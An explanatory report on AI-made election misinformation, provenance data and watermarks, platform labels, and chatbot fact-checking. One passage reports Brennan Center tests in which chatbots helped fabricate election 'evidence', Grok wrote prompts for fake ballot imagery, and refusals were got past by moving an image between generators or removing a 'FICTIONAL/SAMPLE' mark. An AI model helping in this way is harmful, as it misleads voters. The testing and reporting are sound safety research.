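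AI-made posts received about 10% more views, 11% more reposts and 34% more likes than other misleading posts, after the researchers adjusted for the type of media, the month, and features of the account such as its age and number of followers. The large gap in likes fits the lighter subject matter, since people can like a funny fake without believing it. All of these posts had attracted enough attention for users to write and approve a correction, so the results may not hold for fakes that nobody noticed.

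The evidence on who posted AI-made misinformation is mixed. According to the abstract, it came more often from smaller accounts, but the average account in the AI group had about 951,000 followers, against 586,000 in the other group. Both could be true, because a few very large accounts can raise an average. Accounts that posted AI-made misinformation leaned slightly further to the right, judging by the American politicians and other public figures they followed. The researchers could estimate this for only about a third of the posts.

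### Cheaper ways to fake

Most misleading content still needs no AI. For example, someone who wants to keep voters at home on election day can post a real but four-year-old photograph of a long queue outside the town hall with the caption "polling station right now". The Texas Tribune (2026) points out that edited clips and out-of-context images were part of election disinformation well before AI, and describes AI as a faster and more accessible tool for the same purpose.

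In 2024, fabricated political content was more often made without AI than with it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases of AI use in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that the creators of the deceptive half could have made similar content cheaply without AI. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, in which "cheap fakes" made without AI outnumbered AI-made content about the 2024 US election by seven to one.

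Their argument about cost is weaker for 2026. Without AI, a campaign could have hired an actor to play Sherrod Brown at a birthday party, but few viewers would have mistaken the actor for Brown. AI has made a convincing likeness cheap, and the jump in advertising from almost nothing to $187 million in two years suggests that campaigns are taking advantage of this. AI offers much less of an advantage for producing a false caption or a misleading statistic. Most of the misleading messages that Yi classified involved no fabrication or alteration, so even a large increase in deepfakes would not change the most common methods.

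### Whether deepfakes change minds

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) presented Americans with invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as either a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. The videos convinced many people that the events had happened, but they were no more convincing than the audio or text, so by this measure a deepfake is about as dangerous as a false news story.

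A convincing fake can still hurt its target. In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2021) showed Dutch participants a deepfake of a politician making an offensive joke. Those who saw it thought less of him than the control group did, but viewed his party similarly. The experiment had only 278 participants, and it measured attitudes soon after a single viewing. In a real campaign, the politician and his supporters would deny that he said it, and weeks might pass before the vote.

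Both experiments used older technology than the 2026 campaigns had. Better fakes could deceive more people, but voters have also seen many more fakes by now and may be warier. Drolsbach and Pröllochs used a language model to rate how believable a general audience would find the posts in their sample from X, which is weaker evidence than asking people. The ratings differed little, with 45% of the AI-made posts and 42% of the others rated highly believable. A slightly larger share of the AI-made posts also fell into the lowest category.

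The midterm results also do not show whether AI-generated ads swayed voters. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, think campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his race, but without the ads he might have won by more, and Republican losses might have been heavier. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads, ideally by assigning them at random.

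The ads may also hurt their sponsors. FiftyPlusOne argues that evidence of this is growing and points to Americans' distrust of AI. The finding that 95% object to invented speech would be consistent with a backlash, but people often tell pollsters they dislike negative advertising, and campaigns keep buying it.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also do harm by making people doubt what is genuine. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Michigan was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit a politician gains from such a denial the "liar's dividend". This benefit grows as the public learns how good fakes have become, so warnings about deepfakes can make false denials more plausible.

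*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to measure how much politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals misinformation. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation, apologised, or said nothing. The false denial won back more support than apologising or staying silent when the evidence was a written report, but it largely failed when participants saw the scandal on video. False denials had no measurable effect on general trust in the media.

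That exception for video may not have lasted, because the researchers ran their experiments before campaigns could cheaply make lifelike fake videos of an opponent, when real recordings were still hard to dismiss as fake. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes. Ridout fears that some will respond by believing nothing.

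Some experimental evidence supports that fear. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed British participants a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain had less trust in news on social media. A politician caught on camera may benefit from denying the footage even if the denial only leaves voters unsure.

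## Tracing and labelling fabricated images, audio and video

Suppose someone in the fictional town of Eastmere asks an AI company's image generator for a picture of a masked man emptying a sack of ballots into a drop box outside the town hall. The company can refuse the request or mark the file, and a platform can read the mark and label the picture before voters see it. An early failure weakens the later safeguards, because a platform cannot read a mark that the generator never added.

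### Refusal by the generator

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested whether AI tools would refuse requests to help fabricate election content. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The researchers first asked chatbots how to make fake evidence for familiar election conspiracy theories look convincing, and all of the chatbots helped. They then asked for 100 ready-made prompts that would work in any image tool. Most refused, but Grok wrote the prompts and replied that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities.

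With those prompts, every tool produced convincing fakes. The ones Ahmed describes include a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. The researchers easily got around some of the refusals. When they asked the generator Runway for someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. They uploaded the result to Google's Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots when asked. The slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a Homeland Security memo but offered one marked "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE", and the faster version then removed the mark on request.

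For *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the image prompts on six generators in October and found real improvement at only one company, apparently OpenAI, since ChatGPT now answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) adds that an invisible watermark remained and that the other generators had changed little. Because the researchers were trying to get fakes, their results show that a determined user can succeed but don't measure how often a casual user would.

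OpenAI refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the main candidates in the month before the 2024 US election, according to Greene et al. (2025), but a user who is refused can try a different generator. Earlier that year, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, obtained election disinformation from Midjourney in 65% of its attempts, even though the company prohibited images meant to influence elections. Someone in Eastmere could also download a model and run it at home, where no company sees the prompt.

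### Signed provenance data

An image generator can attach provenance data, which records how a file was made and edited, to the pictures it makes. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Under this standard, the generator writes a short record of which tool made the picture and whether an AI model produced it. It then computes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one pixel does. Finally, it signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the company holds. The file also carries a certificate, which names the company and contains a matching public key. Anyone's software can then make three checks:

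1. The signature must match the public key. If it doesn't, someone has altered the record.
2. A hash computed from the file as it is now must equal the hash in the record. If it doesn't, someone has altered the picture.
3. The certificate must come from an issuer that the checker trusts, since a forger could otherwise invent a company and sign in its name.

An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed record, which refers back to the earlier one. A newspaper could therefore crop a photograph without breaking the chain of records.

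The standard makes it hard to alter a signed file unnoticed, but the signature is very easy to remove because the record is stored alongside the picture in the file and is not part of the picture itself. A platform may discard the record when it compresses an upload, or the poster in Eastmere may post a screenshot, which does not include the record. Viewers get no warning that a record was removed, because the new file looks like the billions of ordinary photographs that never had one.

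Even an intact record proves only where content came from, not whether it is true. The four-year-old photograph of a queue captioned "polling station right now" could have valid camera credentials and still mislead. The recorded date would help a reader who looked it up, but none of the three checks covers the caption. A camera pointed at a screen could also sign a genuine photograph of a fake image. Conversely, AI-generated content can be accurate, as in a chart of the correct election results. A California Assembly committee analysis blurs the distinction between synthetic and false when it describes the first step of the state's plan as labelling all AI-generated content "fake".

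### Hidden watermarks

A hidden watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. The best-known example, Google DeepMind's SynthID, uses two neural networks trained together, one to make changes too small for people to notice and the other to recognise them.

A simpler scheme shows how a detector can read such a signal. Suppose the generator divides the Eastmere picture into 10,000 patches, and a secret key lists each patch as "slightly lighter" or "slightly darker" than its surroundings. The generator nudges the patches towards the key. In an unmarked picture about half the patches, 5,000, would match the key by luck, with a standard deviation of 50. If the detector finds 5,500 matches, the excess is

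(5,500 − 5,000) ÷ 50 = 10 standard deviations

which is far too large to be luck. Compression might reduce the count to 5,200. That is still 4 standard deviations above the average, a result that only about one unmarked picture in 30,000 would produce. If someone had another AI model repaint the scene, the count might fall to 5,050, which about one unmarked picture in six would reach by chance. The detector could then no longer tell.

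The company must therefore choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also wrongly flags more genuine photographs. A missing watermark proves little at any threshold, since the picture may come from a camera, from a generator that adds no watermark, or from one whose watermark this detector cannot read. Norden points out that California's law does not require a company to make its marks readable by other companies' tools.

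AI companies' detection tools can miss images made with the companies' own generators. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reports a test it ran with the human rights group WITNESS after new rules took effect in August 2026. Seven of the 13 companies they examined had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image made with its own generator.

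### Judging from the media alone

If the Eastmere picture has neither a record nor a readable watermark, a detector must rely on its appearance alone. Developers train detectors on large collections of real and AI-made media to recognise statistical traces that generators leave, for example in the fine texture of an image. The detector then gives each new file a score. However, new generators leave different traces. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. A standard measure of performance was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

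Many voters will ask a chatbot whether an image or recording is real, but most of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-made media, even media they had generated themselves. Some linked the fakes to real events or credited them to real photographers. A chatbot normally keeps no record of the images it has made for other people, so unless it checks the file for marks, it judges its own images by their appearance, as it would any other picture.

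In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, Ahmed (2026) found that most chatbots were still not looking for the marks in October. Norden describes Gemini as the exception. In tests after 2 August, when California's law took effect, Gemini read the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture, and identified AI images more accurately. It also told users when the metadata was inconclusive.

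Detectors that judge appearance don't need the faker's cooperation, which is a large advantage, but they make mistakes that outsiders cannot easily check. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a Resemble AI study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. The company flagged 3,379 files, or one in 11, as containing AI media and found a disclosure on only two of them. But Resemble AI sells detection software, and some of the flagged files may have been genuine photographs. Because most posts are genuine, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms.

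### How often a label appears

If the Eastmere picture reaches a platform with its marks intact, users will see a label only if the platform reads that kind of mark and chooses to display the result. Indicator has tested this twice by posting AI-made content and counting the labels. In the first audit, in autumn 2025, it published 516 posts on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

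The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools in March 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved.

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains much of this pattern. The IPTC is a standards body for the news industry, and it maintains an older, unsigned metadata field that can also identify a picture as AI-made. The generators wrote different marks, and the platforms looked for different ones:

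| Generator and its mark | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: C2PA record, simpler version | Read it | Read it | Apparently did not look for it |
| Google: C2PA record, more complex version | Read it | Missed it | Apparently did not look for it |
| Meta AI: IPTC field | Missed it | Read it | Read it in some images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three generators, which fits their scores of 67%. The unlabelled content came from well-known tools, nobody was trying to disguise it, and the platforms had promised to label it. In its February election plan, Meta lists C2PA among the signals it uses for labels. Some platforms may detect more than they show. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many read C2PA data for internal purposes without displaying it.

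Labelling rates are lower for misleading content. In Science Feedback's October 2025 sample, 16.5% of AI-made misinformation carried a visible label, including labels added by the creators. The report gives 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and nothing for the rest. These figures are probably shares of the AI-made misinformation on all the platforms together, because they add up to 16.7%, close to the overall figure. They cannot be each platform's own rate, because the overall rate could then be no higher than 14%. If each platform contributed a similar number of relevant posts, TikTok supplied about 60% of the AI-made misinformation, and a little under a quarter of TikTok's carried a label, compared with about 4% of YouTube's.

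Users can also miss a label that is present. At the time of the study, TikTok put its label on the video itself and YouTube put it in the description below, while Meta's "AI info" label could require opening a menu. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) reports that YouTube made its labels more prominent during 2026 and began to automatically label some realistic AI content that uploaders had not disclosed. TikTok joined the C2PA's steering committee and expanded its own detection in July, according to *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026). X, which had no labelling rule in 2025, was testing automatic tags by November (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). The 2025 percentages may therefore understate current labelling, but no later audit has measured by how much.

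### What a label does to readers

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with different labels. Some labels described how the content was made, such as "AI-generated", while others warned that it could mislead. All of them reduced belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post, such as by sharing it. Readers may doubt a picture and still share it because it is funny or attacks people they dislike.

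Labelling content as AI-generated also lowers trust in it when it is accurate. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed "AI-generated" meant no human had been involved. The experiments used headlines, so the size of the effect may differ for pictures, but the label could plausibly also lower trust in an accurate AI-made chart.

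The wording of a label can therefore cause harm. Meta's label originally read "Made with AI". In 2024, photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The vaguer wording leads to fewer false accusations, but it is also less informative for someone looking at an invented crime. A warning such as "misleading" would be more useful to voters in Eastmere, but a platform cannot base it on a watermark, because someone has to establish that nobody emptied a sack of ballots into that box.

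Labels may also change how people judge unlabelled content. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the "implied truth effect". In one experiment, participants who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. Other participants, who saw a "false" stamp on some of the false headlines, were willing to share only 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped ones. They apparently took the missing stamp as a sign that someone had checked the story. When the researchers also stamped some true headlines "true", the effect disappeared, since a missing stamp no longer suggested approval.

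The effect could be worse for AI labels, because platforms miss so many fakes. Suppose 20% of the pictures in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels a share s of those and no real ones. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made is then

0.20 × (1 − s) ÷ (1 − 0.20 × s)

If a platform labels 16.5% of AI pictures, the chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made is about 17%, so a missing label should barely reassure anyone. A viewer who believes the platform catches 90% of them would put the chance at about 2%. That mistaken belief causes the harm, and a platform encourages it by advertising its labels while missing most fakes. But Pennycook and colleagues studied fact-checking stamps on headlines, and people may not read as much into a missing AI label.

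### The rules in December 2026

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, it applies to generators with more than 1 million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. The companies behind these generators must put hidden provenance data in their output, offer users a visible mark, and provide a free public detector. The seven companies without a dedicated detector therefore appear to be breaking the law. Users choose whether to add the visible mark, so someone who wants to deceive can leave it off.

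An amendment signed in October 2025 extended the California AI Transparency Act to large online platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and other recording devices, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). As signed, it requires platforms from 1 January 2027 to check uploads for provenance data and show users what they find, and it forbids them from knowingly removing the data. New cameras must offer provenance data from 2028. If companies comply, the mismatches that Indicator found should become rarer. Lawmakers were already considering amending the Act when it came into force, so these requirements may change.

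Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act also began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generators to make their output detectable by machine as AI-made, and according to Indicator, all providers had to do so by 2 December 2026. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for obvious art and satire. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and 82 companies have signed the section that commits them to building a detector.

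Article 50 places these duties on those who build and use AI systems, not on the platforms that host the output. It also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A party that published the Eastmere picture would have to disclose that it was AI-made, but a resident who made it as a private prank might not.

The United States has no equivalent national law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reported in 2026 that neither chamber of Congress had considered legislation on AI-generated images outside the context of sexual abuse. By the end of 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in political messages. Most require disclosure, often only in a set period before the vote, and a few ban some deepfakes outright. Michigan, for example, requires a disclaimer on deceptive AI media about a candidate in the 90 days before an election. The ad attacking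 Abdul El-Sayed there disclosed its use of AI, so a rule requiring only disclosure would not have kept it off the air.

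## Checking claims: professional fact-checkers and language models

A provenance record can show that an AI model generated a picture of someone stuffing a ballot box, but not whether anybody really stuffed one. Someone has to check the claim itself. For years, journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact and Full Fact did most of this work. X users now also ask chatbots to check claims, and did so more than a million times between February and September 2025.

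### One claim, two checks

Around the 2024 US election, articles described a lawsuit alleging that up to 11,000 non-citizens were on Nevada's voter roll and that several thousand had voted in 2020. Recent major races in the state had been decided by fewer than 10,000 votes. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) used the story in an experiment as an example of a false election rumour. Suppose a Facebook user shortens the story to "Thousands of non-citizens voted in Nevada in 2020."

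A professional fact-checker must first choose which of thousands of posts to check. Meta's *How fact-checking works* explains that the company's software helps by picking out posts that users flag as false or that attract disbelieving comments. According to PolitiFact, fact-checkers then use their own editorial standards to decide which of these to check.

The next step is to find evidence. The fact-checker would read the court filing to see how the plaintiffs arrived at 11,000. If they had compared the voter roll with old driving-licence records, for example, the number could include people who had since become citizens. She would also ask state officials how many illegal votes they had confirmed.

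She then chooses a rating. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* lists six: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. If she found that the evidence did not support the claim of thousands of illegal votes, she would probably rate the post False. A more careful user might have written "A lawsuit alleges that 11,000 non-citizens are registered in Nevada", which accurately describes the lawsuit. That version could still be rated Missing Context, which covers posts that repeat someone else's false claim without questioning it.

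The fact-checker explains the verdict in an article, and Meta attaches a notice to the post. Meta's software adds the same notice to identical or nearly identical copies. It generally doesn't add the notice to posts that make the same claim in other words, because a small change in phrasing can make a false claim true. A post saying "Nevada let foreigners vote by the thousand" would therefore get no notice until a fact-checker rated it too.

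On X, a user who doubts the Nevada claim can select it for checking by replying to the post with "@grok is this true?" The model searches the web, weighs what it finds and writes a verdict with a short explanation. It relies on what officials and reporters have already published, since it doesn't phone the election office. The model reads each post afresh, so it can still check a claim that has been reworded. But its answer appears under only one post, so someone who sees a copy elsewhere has to ask again.

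In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 fact-checking requests to Grok from January and February 2026. The median response time was 59 seconds. Of the answers, 30% named a source or gave a link, 60% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 10% offered no evidence. Most users therefore could not easily check Grok's work.

Grok and professional fact-checkers also judge different claims. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the questioned posts to be true. In a collection of checks by 39 professional organisations, only 8% of the verdicts were "true". Professionals choose what to check, and they mostly choose claims that turn out to be wrong. A reader who wrongly doubts an accurate story will therefore rarely find a professional check that confirms it.

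### What Meta did with the verdicts

Meta built the largest system for using fact-checkers' verdicts to change what people see in a feed. Under the rules it still applied outside the United States in 2025, Meta labels posts rated False or Altered and sharply reduces their distribution, with a smaller reduction for posts rated Partly False. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, posts rated Missing Context generally get a label but keep their reach. Meta warns users who try to share a rated post and notifies those who already have. Accounts that repeatedly share False or Altered content can lose recommendations, reach and the ability to earn money. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, the company does not remove a post just because a fact-checker has rated it.

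The Nevada post claiming "Thousands of non-citizens voted" would therefore largely drop out of people's feeds, while the version about the lawsuit would keep its audience and carry a notice.

Fact-checkers could not have rated either sentence if a Senate candidate had posted it, because Meta exempted politicians' own words, along with photos and videos clearly labelled as their campaigns' work. Meta's reasons, quoted in Poynter (2022), were that politicians' words already receive more scrutiny than anyone else's, especially where the press is free, and that limiting them would leave people less informed about their representatives. This is a better argument against demoting a politician's post than against labelling it, since a label leaves the words in view and tells voters more about them. The exemption also excluded a major source of misleading claims, since politicians were behind 44%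 of the messages in Yi's collection.

Fact-checkers objected. *When politicians make claims, we are journalists* (2026) found that they saw checking politicians as central to their work, remained committed to it, and pressed the platforms to be open about who counts as a "politician".

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with a version of Community Notes. *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram* (Hammer, 2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that the company had reached a point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Two days later the fact-checkers replied in *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world’s fact-checkers* (International Fact-Checking Network, 2025) that the programme had helped protect millions of users from hoaxes and conspiracy theories.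 They also pointed out that Meta had never let them remove content or accounts, and that it had consistently praised the standards it was now questioning.

The fact-checkers were right about removal, but this only partly answers the charge of censorship, because a False rating did hide a post from most of the people who would otherwise have seen it. However, Meta set that penalty, and it could have dropped the demotion while keeping the ratings and labels.

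The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote after the change. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that some notes users wrote during the campaign corrected politicians, whom the old exemption had protected.

### What corrections do to belief

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reviews experiments on corrections and warning labels and reports that both typically reduce belief in false claims and willingness to share them. The effects are mostly in the same direction for supporters of different parties and for people who distrust fact-checkers. Corrections rarely strengthen the false belief.

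However, the effects are sometimes modest and may fade. Some people continue to rely on a falsehood after seeing it corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence of misinformation. A voter might accept that the Nevada figure was wrong and still find the election there suspicious weeks later.

Wack and Warren cite experiments by Hoes and colleagues in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons reduced belief in false information but also made factual information seem less credible. Checks that confirm true claims can strengthen belief in them, which makes the shortage of "true" verdicts more harmful.

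Researchers show corrections to the participants in their experiments, but most people who come across a rumour online never see a fact-check of it. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) compared the spread of election rumours with that of the relevant fact-checks and found the three weaknesses in its title. Language models could help with all three if their answers are accurate enough.

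### How accurate models are on recent claims

In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) built a test from corrections that X users wrote in 2025 and other users rated helpful. They turned the corrections and the posts being corrected into 15,992 short factual claims about politics and finance, in five languages, and labelled each one true or false. They tested language models on the 3,578 most recent claims.

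| Model | Neither reasoning nor search | With extra reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok-4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

The scores are not simple percentages of correct answers. For each of the two labels, the researchers combined precision (how often the model is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the claims that deserve the label receive it):

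F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The final score is the average of the F1 scores on true and false claims. About 63% of the test claims were true, so a model that answered "true" every time would have a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1 on true claims, for an F1 of 0.77. Its F1 on false claims would be 0, making its average about 39 out of 100. GPT-5-nano without reasoning or search did no better than this.

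Web search improved every model more than extra reasoning did. With search, Grok-4.3 scored 86 on English political claims and 80 on Spanish ones. Even a perfect fact-checker might not score 100, because the researchers' own audit confirmed the labels on only 90.3% of the examples it covered. Some of the disputed claims depended on contested questions of history or law, such as the status of Kashmir.

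These scores may understate or overstate how well models check a claim posted this morning. They could be too low because stronger models have appeared since the test, and too high because the models judged claims from 2025 using a web that may have contained later articles settling the matter. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) measured this advantage on another collection of real claims. Accuracy was 78.2% with only documents published before the claim, and 6.3 points higher with later ones as well. Choosing claims newer than a model's training data does not fully solve the problem either. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that some recent claims concern old events or policies, so a model can answer them from memory.

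Finer verdicts are much harder. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models, now outdated, to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact uses six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Without search, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that reasoning added only 0.06 on average and that search gave uneven gains.

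The best model reached 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles. These summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts and usually covered the right article, so the model mostly had to recognise a claim that a professional had already checked. That ability would be very useful for finding the reworded copies of the Nevada rumour that Meta's matching software misses, but the result does not show that a model can check a new claim.

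Whether people trust a model may also depend on the sources it chooses. Nearly 99% of the rated sources in the PolitiFact test were generally credible, but the mix leaned left. In a smaller test of 100 claims, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o relied more often on poor ones for sensitive topics.

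### Where the models fail

**Recent events** are hard for a model to check because there is little to search, and the first pages to appear may be wrong. In June 2025, as AI-generated footage and recycled clips of the war between Israel and Iran spread on X, users asked Grok which were real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented inaccurate and conflicting answers.

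Models can also fail when good evidence is available. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) used 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, so an answer from memory would usually be out of date. It examined why models with web search still failed to use the available evidence, and recorded how often they answered from the previews on a results page without opening any pages.

**Missing evidence** is harder to overcome. A chatbot that only searched the web could not have found the older NHS appointment figures before Full Fact obtained them, however well it reasoned.

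Checking images takes different skills, such as finding the original of a recycled photograph. The CommunityFact scores do not cover images because the researchers left out corrections about media. In its account of the war that began in February 2026, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok missed manipulated material in some cases and correctly identified it in others, sometimes by citing professional fact-checkers. Only about 5% of the questions Grok answered in Wack and Warren's sample were about whether an image or video was authentic.

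These tests barely cover **claims that mislead without being false**. CommunityFact allows only "true" and "false", so a model that marked the sentence about the Nevada lawsuit as true would earn full credit but leave the reader with the wrong impression. In ordinary use, Grok can give a mixed answer, as it did for 20% of the posts it answered in early 2026. It is unknown whether those answers identified the missing context.

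### Asking Grok and Perplexity on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, two rival chatbots that answered questions on X. Most of the requests concerned politics, economics and current events. Indicator reports that "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after its launch on X. Some people ask only to mock the author of a post, but most requests appear to be sincere.

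The researchers compared the bots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the humans agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, used 188 posts and three professionals. In that version, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

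Grok therefore matched a professional's verdict nearly as often as a second professional did, partly because the posts were hard to rate. The mistakes were not necessarily equally serious, since two experts might differ over a subtle point of interpretation while a chatbot gets a plain fact wrong.

Grok and Perplexity also differed from each other. They gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and opposite ratings of "true" and "false" to 13.6%. The remaining third or so were milder disagreements. Agreement was much closer when Wack and Warren excluded unclear cases, with Perplexity matching 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

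People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties more often asked about posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. A slant at one company could not easily explain why both bots' ratings followed this pattern, especially since xAI has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. But the two bots may rely on similar sources, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence.

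In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional checks had in earlier studies. However, participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

### Checks from a chatbot on the other side

If people choose a chatbot that shares their politics, they might ignore corrections from any other. He and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 705 Americans, using two versions of a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and wrote from a left-leaning perspective, and the other searched right-leaning outlets and wrote from a right-leaning perspective. Both also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible.

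Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first experiment, everyone discussed four headlines with a left-leaning chatbot and four with a right-leaning one. In the second, participants chose one of the two chatbots. About 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

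| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. Participants' trust rose less when a chatbot they saw as politically distant confirmed a true headline that was uncomfortable for their side. For false headlines, this distance had no detectable effect.

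Wrong verdicts were also persuasive. Suppose a chatbot correctly recognises 85% of true headlines and calls the rest false. With the figures from the first experiment, the average change in trust in a true headline is

0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96 ≈ +0.65

The gain disappears at 50% accuracy. The chatbots in the experiment recognised between 80% and 91% of true headlines, but the researchers had designed them for this task. An earlier ChatGPT model recognised only 15%. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that its checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

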